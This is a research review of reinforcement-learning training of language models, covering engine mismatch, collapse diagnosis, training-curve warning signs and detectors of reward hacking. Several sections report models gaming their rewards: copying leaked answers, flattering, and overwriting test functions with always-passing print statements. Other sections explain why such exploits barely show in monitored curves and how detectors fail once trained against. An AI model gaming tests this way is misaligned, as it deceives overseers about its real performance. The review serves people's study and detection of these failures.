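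Zhong and colleagues explain the two failures differently. Recomputing compares two versions of the training engine's policy, neither of which generated the rollouts, and this distorted the loss most for tokens with negative advantages. Taking the probabilities from vLLM fixes that error, but the optimizer still improves the policy as the training engine computes it, and part of the improvement does not carry over to the inference engine. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics, the log-probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact. Because this measurement covers only the start of training, it does not establish that these errors add up to a collapse.

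Corrections to the loss can make up for much of the mismatch. The best combination weighted each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, capped at 2, and discarded responses with too much accumulated mismatch. Its reward curve stayed close to VeXact's.

### Rounding errors and expert selection

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to the number format. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but coarse steps. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in the older FP16, whose steps are eight times finer. The wide range helps when training a model from scratch, but it matters less in reinforcement learning, which starts from a model whose numbers already have a settled range. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. In BF16, the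 mismatch grew considerably with response length.

Their test set contains only problems that the model can learn to solve. They sampled 40 answers to each problem in a large mathematics collection and kept the 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A reliable algorithm should get close to 100% on these. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training program and 84% in another, then collapsed. In FP16, training reached 99%. Another run kept BF16 in the training engine but switched the inference engine to a 32-bit format, and it also remained stable, although generation was almost three times slower. This run is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, because neither the reward nor the training engine's precision had changed.

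Rounding explains less of the mismatch in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) loaded identical weights into two engines and compared their log-probabilities at 6,000 positions. In an ordinary model, 0.003% of the log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5, compared with 9.87% in a mixture-of-experts model. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts a layer selects, and that changes the input to every later layer.

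The two engines selected different experts in an average of 3.7 of the model's 24 layers. Where they disagreed in at least seven layers, 18.5% of the differences were above 0.5, compared with 4.5% where they agreed in every layer. Even with full agreement, the differences were spread three times as widely as in the ordinary model, so expert selection at the current token cannot be the only cause. The model's average accuracy after training was 31.0% with or without FP16, although Qi and colleagues had found that FP16 made training more stable for a larger mixture-of-experts model.

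### Mismatch as a result of the optimization

Zhang and colleagues argue that precision is not the root of the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with fresh rollouts and one update per batch. Around step 100, average response length jumped from 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Around step 300, validation accuracy collapsed and the mismatch rose sharply. The gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, had been climbing, although it should shrink as a model learns to solve its training problems. The researchers take this as a sign that noise increasingly dominated the updates. A run in FP16 collapsed similarly.

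Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch and delayed the failure. This suggests that the mismatch is not just rounding noise, which should not depend on the size of the updates. Zhang and colleagues suspect that large updates move the weights into regions where small numerical differences have bigger effects. They also show that a tenfold cut in the learning rate leaves about a tenth of the progress per step but only about a hundredth of the damage from random noise, because progress scales with the learning rate and the damage scales with its square.

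A low learning rate from the start would waste the healthy early phase, so the scheduler times its cuts by the jump in length. It first halves the learning rate at about 1.8 times the step at which length surged, then halves it again each time that many more steps pass, down to a tenth of the original value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, length surged at step 110 and the first cut came at step 204; for an 8-billion-parameter model, the steps were 90 and 160. Both runs remained stable. Delaying the smaller model's first cut to step 250 only postponed its collapse.

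The factor of 1.8 is based on these two models. A first cut at step 125 also stabilized the smaller model, and a cut at step 100 did little harm to the larger one, so a fixed cut at around step 150 might have worked for both. Zhang and colleagues also did not vary length on its own, so the surge may help cause the collapse or may only precede it.

Their findings are compatible with the VeXact experiments. Removing the mismatch prevented collapse without a change in learning rate, and lowering the learning rate prevented collapse with the same two engines. Both results make sense if numerical errors start the collapse and large updates amplify them.

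Whether the numerical errors themselves grow is less clear. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the total difference with one extra calculation, which runs the training engine on the weights that generated the rollouts:

log p_now − log q = (log p_now − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

The first bracket is the policy lag, caused by changes in the weights since generation. The second is the numerical discrepancy between the engines. Li and colleagues used an inference engine with low-precision 8-bit numbers, and the discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout training. However, they trained for only 40 steps, to take their measurements before any collapse. In Zhang and colleagues' runs the rollouts were always fresh, so all of the mismatch was numerical, and it grew. Qi and colleagues saw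 the mismatch grow before the collapse with every algorithm that failed. The discrepancy may be steady in healthy runs and grow in failing ones.

A formula from Yu and colleagues suggests how a change in the policy could increase the mismatch without any change in the software. If the engines' log-odds for a token differ by ε, the ratio of its probabilities is

p / q = p + (1 − p) · e^ε

With ε = 0.3, the ratio is 1.003 for a token with p = 0.99 but 1.24 for one with p = 0.3, so a policy that moves toward less certain tokens will show more mismatch. This effect can't be the main cause of the mismatch in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, because their scheduler kept entropy higher and the mismatch lower.

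### Training on stale rollouts

Rollouts become stale when the model's weights change after the inference engine has generated the rollouts. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) varied how many times GRPO reuses each batch when training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training became unstable at around eight passes over each batch and had collapsed by sixteen in most setups.

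The number of updates alone does not explain the collapse. Splitting a fresh batch into eight parts and making one update on each did not cause a collapse, although it also gives eight updates per batch. Reusing the same responses was more harmful. Four passes were safe on whole batches but could lead to collapse on split ones, so the two effects add up.

Clipping stops pushing a token once its importance ratio ρ leaves the permitted band, but nothing pulls the ratio back if updates to other tokens carry it further. Çağatan and colleagues replace clipping with a quadratic penalty and maximize

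ρA − (|A| / 2ε) · (ρ − 1)²

For A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the push is 1 at ρ = 1, zero at ρ = 1.2 and −1 at ρ = 1.4, so it reverses once the ratio exceeds 1.2. This extended the range of stable training without changing the reward. At sixteen passes, the 3-billion-parameter base model stayed stable, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models still broke down.

Large training systems also produce stale rollouts because they generate and train simultaneously to save time. Li and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the inference engine kept its initial weights for 40 updates. On Countdown, training on fresh rollouts raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 8.2% to 46.5%, while training on uncorrected stale rollouts lowered it to 0.2%. Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, which subtracts the drift from each update, fully restored accuracy with the 8-bit engine but reached only 12.2% with stale rollouts.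 Errors from policy lag compound because an error in one update moves the weights further from those that generated the rollouts, which makes the next error larger.

Li and colleagues cite a finding that asynchronous GRPO becomes unstable when the learning rate times the number of updates between synchronizations reaches a roughly fixed threshold. Halving the learning rate should therefore allow rollouts to be about twice as old.

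Their failed runs also show that the length of the output is little help in identifying the cause of a collapse. Two runs with Qwen3-1.7B ended with answers of about 26 tokens, and another ended with answers that ran to the length limit. All three used the same reward for correct answers and became less accurate than the untrained model.

### Finding the cause of a collapse

Four measurements help to identify the cause, provided that developers start recording them before the decline:

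| Measurement | Reward at fault | Optimizer at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Rises or stays high | Falls |
| Independently measured quality | Falls or stalls | Falls along with the proxy reward |
| Mismatch between the engines | Has no direct reason to grow | Often grows before or during the collapse |
| Gradient norm | Can shrink as all rollouts come to earn the same reward | Often rises or spikes, sometimes late |

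The first two rows are the most informative. The reward can also increase mismatch, since a reward that favors long answers gives numerical errors more tokens to accumulate over. In Zhong and colleagues' GRPO run with recomputed probabilities, the gradient norm spiked only after the reward declined. The logged KL divergence stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps because it compared two versions of the training engine's policy and left out the inference engine. A steady gradient norm or a flat KL curve therefore does not rule out the optimizer as the cause. If stale data is the cause, the numerical discrepancy may stay small while the policy lag grows, so it helps to log the two separately.

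The best control is to repeat the run from a checkpoint before the decline, with the same reward, problems and learning rate, but with an engine like VeXact, fresh rollouts and one update per batch. If the collapse disappears, mismatch or stale data was necessary for it. If the proxy reward still rises while quality falls, the reward is the cause. Inference in a 32-bit format is a slower substitute for VeXact. FP16 is a less certain substitute because Zhang and colleagues observed a collapse with it. A lower learning rate would be a poor control because it also slows reward hacking.

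The control should run well past the original failure, since a run that no longer breaks down gives the policy more time to exploit flaws in the reward. It also needs several random seeds, because chance can decide whether an unstable run fails. If proxy reward and quality still fall together, the optimizer may have another fault, such as the length bias in the loss. A second control can check for this by keeping the original software and settings but replacing the reward with one based on trusted answers. If the run still collapses, a faulty reward was not necessary for the collapse.

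## Warning signs in the training curves

Repeating a run to find out why it collapsed can take as much compute as the run itself. Detecting the problem early would take less, and most training programs already log possible warning signs: entropy, response length, KL divergence, the gradient norm and the spread of rewards within a group.

A useful warning sign appears early enough to act on and is rare in healthy runs. Its lead time is the number of training steps between the sign and the failure. Suppose one run in ten fails, and a sign appears in 90% of failing runs but also in 30% of healthy ones. Out of 100 runs, it appears in 9 failing runs and 27 healthy ones, so three warnings in four are false. Developers also need to know whether the sign points to instability or to reward hacking, since a fix for one may not help with the other.

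### Longer answers and surer wording

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) made an early case for watching these curves. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with plain PPO against a learned reward. The reward rose and the training loss settled, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the responses correspondingly better, because the policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

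Other curves did change when the reward and the judges' verdicts diverged. Responses grew longer, KL from the initial model rose, and perplexity fell. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability that the policy gives its own tokens, so it falls when entropy falls. The distribution of rewards also developed a long tail that was not visible in the average.

The reward model's mistakes help explain the longer responses. In the Chinese test pairs where it disagreed most with people, it gave the higher score to the notably longer response, which often contained invented facts. An English version also scored a response that asked for more details below one that described kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, as a kind of porridge.

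These signs are less useful as warnings. They appeared at about the same time as the divergence, and the paper doesn't report any lead time. They also produced false alarms when Zheng and colleagues tried different ways of restraining the policy, because length and perplexity shifted early in every run, including the stable ones. KL looked more reliable because it stayed near zero in a stable run whose responses improved, but that run had a KL penalty, which holds KL down by design. The researchers claim only that such curves can reveal serious deviations, and they found it hard to tell apart two models of similar ability.

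### How low is too low for entropy?

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In the first run, which had no entropy control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. Rollouts for the same question became alike, so their rewards stopped differing and learning stalled without any crash. In a separate run with a large entropy bonus, entropy exploded and the text became incoherent. A run with a smaller bonus also failed, but the guide is inconsistent about how. One table lists a slower explosion, and another lists a return of the pressure toward collapse.

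Verma recommends intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, and estimates that such signs appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The threshold does not transfer well to other experiments. It would have interrupted Jin and colleagues' standard GRPO run, which ended at 0.018 nats but with accuracy within half a point of their best variant.

Entropy can be too low even at five times Verma's threshold. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with fixed settings, and its entropy mostly stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 nats. When they added a penalty for responses near the length limit, entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 nats, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME leveled off at 50% instead of 55%.

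Measuring the relative fall in entropy instead doesn't separate the cases. Entropy fell by 63% in the search agent, which stopped learning, but the model trained with the length penalty merely learned less, even though its entropy was almost 60% below its usual level. Steady entropy doesn't guarantee success either. One of Verma's coding agents had stable entropy while its reward declined, and another had stable entropy for 146 steps without learning.

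Entropy may be more informative before reinforcement learning starts. In *Ring-lite* (2025), the Ling Team at Inclusion AI first trained two models on long worked solutions, for different numbers of passes over the data (epochs). They then trained each version with reinforcement learning. More supervised epochs went with lower entropy and an earlier collapse of the reward, in both a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary 7-billion-parameter one. The table shows average scores on four tests of mathematics, science and programming:

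| Supervised epochs | 7-billion-parameter model, final score | Gain from reinforcement learning | Mixture-of-experts model, final score | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.60 | +10.19 | 46.05 | +3.03 |
| 3 | 54.31 | +11.03 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 53.62 | +5.62 | 50.91 | +8.76 |
| 7 | not reported | not reported | 53.07 | +7.27 |
| 9 | 51.02 | +0.13 | 53.05 | +7.93 |

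After nine epochs, the ordinary model gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning. The mixture-of-experts model gained about as much after nine epochs as after seven, so an earlier collapse did not always mean a worse final score. The team recommends starting from a checkpoint with an entropy of 0.3 to 0.5.

This sign gives the earliest possible warning, because developers can check it before reinforcement learning starts. But it is only a correlation, since extra epochs change a model in many ways and the team did not vary entropy on its own. The experiments also link the sign only to instability. They based rewards on checks of correct answers and did not look for reward hacking.

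### Length, gradients and reward spread

A sharp fall in response length can be harmless. In the main run of He, Qu and colleagues, responses shrank from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000. They stayed in that range while the reward kept rising, and training continued to step 4,380 without a collapse. The average score on nine mathematics tests rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. A rule that stopped training when length halved would have ended this run before most of its training. A surge in length has been a more reliable warning sign in one setting. Zhang and colleagues used it to decide when to cut the learning rate, but they based the rule on only two models.

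The Ling Team found that when the total number of tokens in a batch varied widely from step to step, the gradient norm rose and sometimes spiked before the reward collapsed. To test the connection, they kept the total nearly constant by selecting responses for each update until they reached about 410,000 tokens. Length, gradients and reward all became steadier than with GRPO. This suggests that the fluctuations contributed to the collapse, although the team's method also includes an entropy bonus, which may also have helped. Fluctuating length is most useful as a sign of a faulty optimizer. Gradient spikes come too late to serve as a warning in some other runs, as in the GRPO experiment where the norm spiked only after the reward had declined.

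Reward spread is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. When it reaches zero, GRPO has nothing to learn from. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of p, it is

spread = √(p(1 − p))

The spread of rewards is 0.5 when half the rollouts succeed and 0.22 when either 5% or 95% do, so it shrinks both when a model masters a problem and when it loses the ability to solve it. The average reward tells these cases apart, but it can't show whether a high success rate is genuine. If a policy learns to fool the check, the spread rises and falls as it would if the policy had learned to solve the problem.

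For agents that use tools over many turns, Verma recommends watching the number of turns per question. In four failed runs of the search agent, it reportedly spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell, so Verma suggests setting an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number. That leaves enough time to save a checkpoint and lower the learning rate. However, according to the summary in Verma's guide, two of the four runs never learned anything, so it is unclear how often the reward fell after a spike.

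Healthy runs can also cross that threshold. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that researches questions about images on the web. Its average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in steps 21 to 25, just over 1.5 times as many, while its validation scores improved. The increase was gradual, and the researchers had raised the limit on tool calls from 25 to 75, so an alarm would need to account for such planned changes.

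### Waiting for the reward to stall

Tai and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining two curves. Entropy normally falls as a policy becomes more confident in useful behavior, as it did in Cui and colleagues' experiments. The Long-MDR rule therefore treats falling entropy as a collapse only if the outcome score has also stopped changing:

H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H  and  |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

Here H̄(u) is the average entropy over the w updates up to update u, and ā(u) is the average outcome score over the same updates. The threshold δ_H sets how far entropy must fall, and δ_a sets how much the score may change. Both conditions must hold for several checks in a row. The outcome score leaves out the bonuses and penalties for the agent's behavior because they could hide a plateau.

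Suppose δ_H is 0.1 and δ_a is 0.01, and entropy falls from 0.40 to 0.25 nats. The update counts toward an alarm if the score rises from 0.500 to 0.505, but not if it rises to 0.560, because the policy is then still improving.

When the alarm went off, the researchers restored the policy and optimizer from step 20, raised the entropy bonus coefficient to 0.005, cut the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and resumed training. Entropy eventually recovered, KL grew more slowly, and validation scores were higher than in the original continuation.

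The alarm goes off only after the score has stalled. Rolling back makes up for the delay if an earlier checkpoint exists and the only harm is wasted computing. Each extra step still wastes a lot of time, because collecting the rollouts took an average of 25 minutes per step after step 5.

One rescue is limited evidence that the method works. The researchers changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so either could explain the recovery. The rescued model's score also depended on the number of tool calls allowed in testing. On one benchmark, the model scored 42.3% with up to 75 turns but 35.7% with up to 50. If the earlier validation scores used a lower limit, part of the apparent improvement came from the extra turns.

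The rule also cannot detect an entropy explosion, such as the rise that preceded the collapses of YSS and colleagues' runs. It can miss a sudden crash, because a rapidly falling score changes by more than δ_a. It may also give a false alarm when a policy has learned all it can, since entropy can keep falling after the score levels off. Resuming from the checkpoint helps check for this, because if the score then rises above the plateau, the first run had stopped improving too early.

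The main problem with using the rule to detect reward hacking is that it gives no warning while the score is rising. In Long-MDR, a language model scores each answer by comparing it with the correct one. If a policy learned to fool the scoring model, its score would keep rising, and the rule would classify the falling entropy as healthy.

### Do the curves move before the hacking?

To answer this, researchers need runs with logs of entropy, length and KL, and an independent measure of when the hacking started. Zheng and colleagues come close, but their curves changed along with the divergence from human judgment, not clearly before it.

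Verma describes a more clearly labeled case, a search agent whose reward added up five parts: a score for correct answers, a score for basing the answer on retrieved text, and penalties for excess searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The agent could earn the points for good behavior even when its answer was wrong. From step 500 to step 1,000, the reward rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Length increased sharply only at step 1,302, about 300 steps after accuracy had fallen. The collapse recurred at step 1,416 when Verma doubled the length limit, so the increase in length was a late symptom of a problem in the reward.

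The account gives no entropy or KL values for this run. The guide's text places the split between reward and accuracy at step 1,302, but its table shows the split by step 1,000. The reported 6.9-point fall in accuracy may also be partly noise. Early evaluations in this project used about 36 questions per dataset. If the averages covered six such datasets and the checkpoints' errors were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of about 8 points between two equally good checkpoints.

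KL is an inconsistent warning sign. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model lost accuracy between steps 15 and 45 while the logged KL barely changed. In a different kind of experiment, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on one mathematics problem at a time. In the plotted examples, reaching a high reward took much more KL growth on a hard problem than on an easy or medium one.

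Some of the hard problems rewarded shortcuts. In one geometry problem, the model wrote only the final answer, 40, without the required reasoning, and the check accepted it. Such harmful problems often reduced accuracy on other problems only after many updates, so a rise in KL might give some warning before accuracy falls. But some hard problems improved accuracy elsewhere, and a large KL does not show that the model took a shortcut, because learning a correct solution that it rarely writes also requires a large change in the policy.

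None of these runs has both a dated start of hacking and full curves for entropy, length and KL, so they can't show that the curves move first. The two with the clearest dates are evidence against it, at least for the curve reported in each. Length changed too late to give warning in the search agent, and KL barely moved while the legal model got worse.

### Why a fluent exploit barely shows

A simple calculation shows how little an exploit needs to change. Suppose a policy uses an exploit, such as flattery, in a share p₀ of its responses. Training raises the share to p₁ but changes nothing about how the policy writes flattering or ordinary responses. The KL divergence per response is then

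KL = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) · log((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

For responses of 500 tokens, this gives:

| Share before training | Share after training | KL per response (nats) | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 1.34 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.65 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 6.36 | 0.013 |
| 0.0001% | 95% | 12.93 | 0.026 |

Even if the policy ends up using the exploit every time, the KL is only log(1/p₀), which is 13.8 nats for an exploit that starts in one response in a million. Verma suggests a maximum KL of about 0.5. If this means 0.5 nats per token, which is how GRPO programs usually log KL, the limit for a 500-token response is 250 nats, and every exploit in the table would stay far below it.

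A limit of 0.5 nats per response would catch all of them, but it would also stop ordinary learning. A policy that goes from solving a problem 20% of the time to 95% has the same KL of 1.34 nats, if its correct and incorrect solutions otherwise stay the same. Hard problems need more KL under the same formula, because raising a rare response from 0.1% to 95% takes 6.36 nats, whether the response is a valid solution or a lucky guess.

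Entropy can change even less. If flattering responses are as varied as ordinary ones, the only change comes from uncertainty about which kind the policy will write. This is at most 0.69 nats per response, or 0.0014 nats per token over 500 tokens. Ordinary fluctuations in the run by He, Qu and colleagues were hundreds of times larger. Length doesn't change if the exploit needs no extra words.

The curves therefore reveal an exploit mainly when it changes the form of the text. Zheng and colleagues could see their policy's exploit partly because the policy had settled on long, predictable responses. The flattery that OpenAI rolled back in GPT-4o had no such obvious form, nor did the readable lists of labels that passed the checker in the logic puzzles. Detecting exploits like these requires a measure that training does not maximize, or possibly detectors that monitor the model's internal states.

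Held-out questions with trusted answers are the most direct such measure, but the test must be large enough to limit chance differences between checkpoints. With 500 questions in each of six datasets, these differences shrink from about 8 points to about 2, so a fall like the search agent's would stand out. For tasks without trusted answers, developers need fresh human ratings or a judge that wasn't used in training. Logging the parts of a combined reward separately takes less work and can show that points for good behavior are rising while correctness falls. Verma also logs each search, the retrieved documents and the type of error, so developers can see how an agent earned its reward.

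## Signals inside the model and forecasts made before training

A policy can exploit the reward with fluent text while its entropy, length and KL stay almost unchanged, so some researchers look for signs of reward hacking inside the reward model or the policy. Others try to forecast, before a run starts, when hacking will become dominant.

### Outliers in the reward model's representation

A reward model converts each response into a list of internal numbers, called a representation, before scoring it. InfoRM, a method from 2024, compresses this representation to keep mainly the information that predicts which response people prefer and to filter out irrelevant features such as length. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) added a test for responses whose compressed representation is unusual.

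The test first records the average μ and the covariance Σ of the representations of responses written before reinforcement learning. For a later response with representation h, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

which measures distance relative to the ordinary spread in each direction. Suppose the representation has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response one unit from the average along the first coordinate has D² = 1, while a response one unit away along the second has D² = 100. If ordinary responses follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them have a D² above 9.2 in this example. The method treats responses beyond such a limit as hacked and calls their share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. This share should be about 1% at the start of training, and a rise suggests hacking.

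Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify hacked responses across four language models and 15 datasets. The hacked responses consistently appeared as outliers, while the trained policies' normal responses stayed close to the original ones. Developers can compute the share of outliers at any point in training and use it to decide when to stop. However, the share rises only once the policy has begun to write hacked responses, and it may not rise if the exploit was common from the start. For example, if a fifth of the original responses flatter the user, flattery is within the normal range, and the outlier share could stay near 1% even if almost every response becomes flattering.

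A related measure uses the policy's final layer and needs no special reward model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, which several of the same researchers presented at the ICML conference in 2025, defines energy loss as

energy loss = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

where the two terms are the sums of the absolute values of the numbers entering and leaving the layer. Energy loss rises gradually during reinforcement learning, and the researchers associate an excessive rise with reward hacking. Their remedy subtracts a penalty for the increase from the reward. Because some increase is normal, an alarm based on energy loss needs a threshold, and the right threshold may differ between models.

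### Reading the policy while it writes

Other detectors use the policy's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They passed both versions' activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each token, a simple classifier estimated the probability that the activations came from the hacking version. The detector averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and reports hacking if the average is at least 0.5.

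The researchers tested the detector on versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the correct labels. The detector's F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of hacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

When the models reasoned before answering, the estimated probability of hacking peaked near the beginning of the response for Llama and near the end for Qwen, so an alarm based only on the opening would suit Llama better. The reported F1 scores use averages over whole answers, so they don't measure how accurate an early alarm would be. The classifier also learned to identify which version of the model wrote a response rather than whether the response was a hack, so it may partly detect traces of the training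 data. Because the models learned to hack from examples, the experiment can't show how many training steps in advance the detector would warn of hacking in reinforcement learning.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested a detector on a model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. They trained the detector without that model's responses. The original model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, solved programming problems whose test program had three known holes. It exploited them in 5 of 1,995 responses, while the updated model did so in 970 after 360 steps of training.

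The researchers trained the detector on 1,035 pieces of reasoning with answers, written by another language model. About half used one of the exploits, a quarter raised an exploit but rejected it, and a quarter solved the problem honestly. The researchers fed these texts through the original model and trained a small network to compress its activations into 128 numbers per token. They also trained the network to predict the next token's compressed numbers, and to use the first number to mark passages that adopt or carry out an exploit. The detector flags a response if at least 20 tokens score above 0.7.

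The researchers then tested it on 553 responses from the updated model:

| Response | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 278 | 0 |
| Not hacking | 14 | 261 |

In ten of the 14 false alarms, a language model acting as judge also marked passages related to hacking. In one, the model committed to an exploit in its reasoning but the response ended before any code appeared, so the rules that check only the final answer counted it as honest.

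The test favored the detector in two ways. The training texts showed the same three exploits that the updated model later used, so the result doesn't cover exploits that nobody anticipated. The researchers had also looked at the updated model's outputs before choosing the threshold for whole responses.

Within a response, a version of the compressed representation trained without hacking labels moved toward states typical of hacking before the first passage the judge marked. Some of that earlier text already discussed exploits, so the lead may be shorter than it looks. All 553 responses came from the end of training, when about half of responses were hacks, so they don't show when in training the first useful alarm would have come.

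A detector can stop being useful once developers use it as a training signal. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu added their detector directly to the training loss, it no longer flagged any of the known hacking responses by step 720.

### Gradient fingerprints in the first training steps

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied mathematics problems whose ID numbers were the correct answers. The models learned to copy the answer and write a plausible solution around it.

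The detector takes a prompt, a response and the model's weights. It computes the gradient that would make the response more likely, for small sets of weights added to the five layers that change the representation most. A random projection compresses this gradient to a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers. A clustering algorithm then divides the fingerprints of all responses into two groups. A language model reads the 16 responses nearest the center of each group to label one group as honest, and every other response gets a score based on its distances to the two centers.

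To find the correct labels in mathematics and programming, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. If a response had been correct with the true hint but became wrong with the false one, they counted it as a hack. In the logic test, which used multiple-choice questions, they looked for correct choices backed by faulty reasoning. They compared the fingerprints with a language model that reads the reasoning, and with TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short and checks how early the model can already give a rewarded answer. The table shows approximate F1 scores in percent:

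| Task | Fingerprints | TRACE | Language model reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Programming | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Mathematics, early steps | 75 (at step 10) | at most 53 | at most 43 |

In mathematics, the fingerprints worked from the first checkpoint tested, at step 5, while hacking became dominant around step 20. Hacking was already common at step 5, making up 20% of responses in the more honest group and 64% in the other, so the overall share was in between. The method therefore detected hacking before it became dominant, but the experiment does not show that it can find the first few cases.

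The clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so accuracy fell once hacks exceeded 90% of responses, and the method would probably fail to separate out hacks that make up one response in a thousand. Naming the groups can also go wrong. In the programming test, the language model judged 94% to 100% of its samples from the better group to be honest, but replacing the hint confirmed only 55% to 59% of that group as honest. This gap may be partly because the language model read only the responses nearest the group's center.

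The early detection was still useful. Wang and colleagues stopped the mathematics run at step 10 and fine-tuned the model on correct responses classed as honest based on their fingerprints. Accuracy without help from the leak rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct responses. When reinforcement learning continued instead, accuracy fell to 5.7%.

### How often an alarm is right

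Most of these tests used many hacked responses, but an early warning has to work when hacks are rare. Suppose 0.1% of rollouts are hacks, and a detector flags 95% of the hacks and 2% of the honest rollouts. Out of 100,000 rollouts, it flags 95 of the 100 hacks and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest rollouts. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 22.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's detector would have the same problem. It flagged 14 of 275 honest responses (5.1%). With that false-alarm rate and the original model's hacking rate of 0.25%, only about 1 in 21 alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every hack.

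Developers don't need to know which rollouts are hacks to notice that hacking has increased. If h is the share of rollouts that hack, the detector in the first example flags a share of

0.95h + 0.02(1 − h) = 0.02 + 0.93h

With no hacking, the share flagged among n rollouts varies around 2% with a standard error of 0.14/√n. The table shows how much hacking it takes to raise the expected share three standard errors above 2%, if each step produces 256 rollouts:

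| Rollouts pooled | Standard error (percentage points) | Hacking share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (1 step) | 0.88 | 2.8% |
| 2,560 (10 steps) | 0.28 | 0.9% |
| 25,600 (100 steps) | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| 204,000 (about 800 steps) | 0.03 | 0.1% |

A detector with 21 false alarms out of every 22 can therefore still reveal a hacking rate of about 1% within ten steps. Pooling rollouts over much longer periods helps less if hacking is spreading, because most of the pooled rollouts then come from steps when hacking was rarer. If the odds of an exploit grow by 10% per step, as in the earlier example of a rare exploit, its share rises from 2.8% to half of all rollouts in about 37 steps.

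The table shows a best case, because pooling removes only random error. If longer answers raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.1%, the increase looks the same as a hacking rate of about 0.1%, however many rollouts developers collect. Errors also tend to occur together, since a detector that misclassifies one response to a problem may misclassify the other 15 in the group.

A second check of the flagged rollouts makes individual alarms more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first detector and makes independent mistakes, about 7 in 10 of the rollouts that both flag are flagged correctly. Two detectors that read the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so running the flagged code against trusted tests is a better second check.

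### When an early signal fades

An alarm that stops can be misleading too. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tests their code. The prompt never suggested doing so. Code that ran earned 0.5, and passing all tests earned another 3. Hacking developed in three phases, with the same pattern in five random seeds for each model:

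| Phase | Approximate steps | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Failed hacking | 0–10 | Rewrote the tests, but with checks that their own solutions failed |
| Retreat | 10–25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success |
| Successful hacking | From 25 | Replaced the tests with print statements that always pass |

By the end of training, Phi hacked 99.9% of test problems when it could change the tests, and Llama hacked 78.9%. When they couldn't change the tests, Phi solved 1.2% and Llama solved 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for models trained without the loophole.

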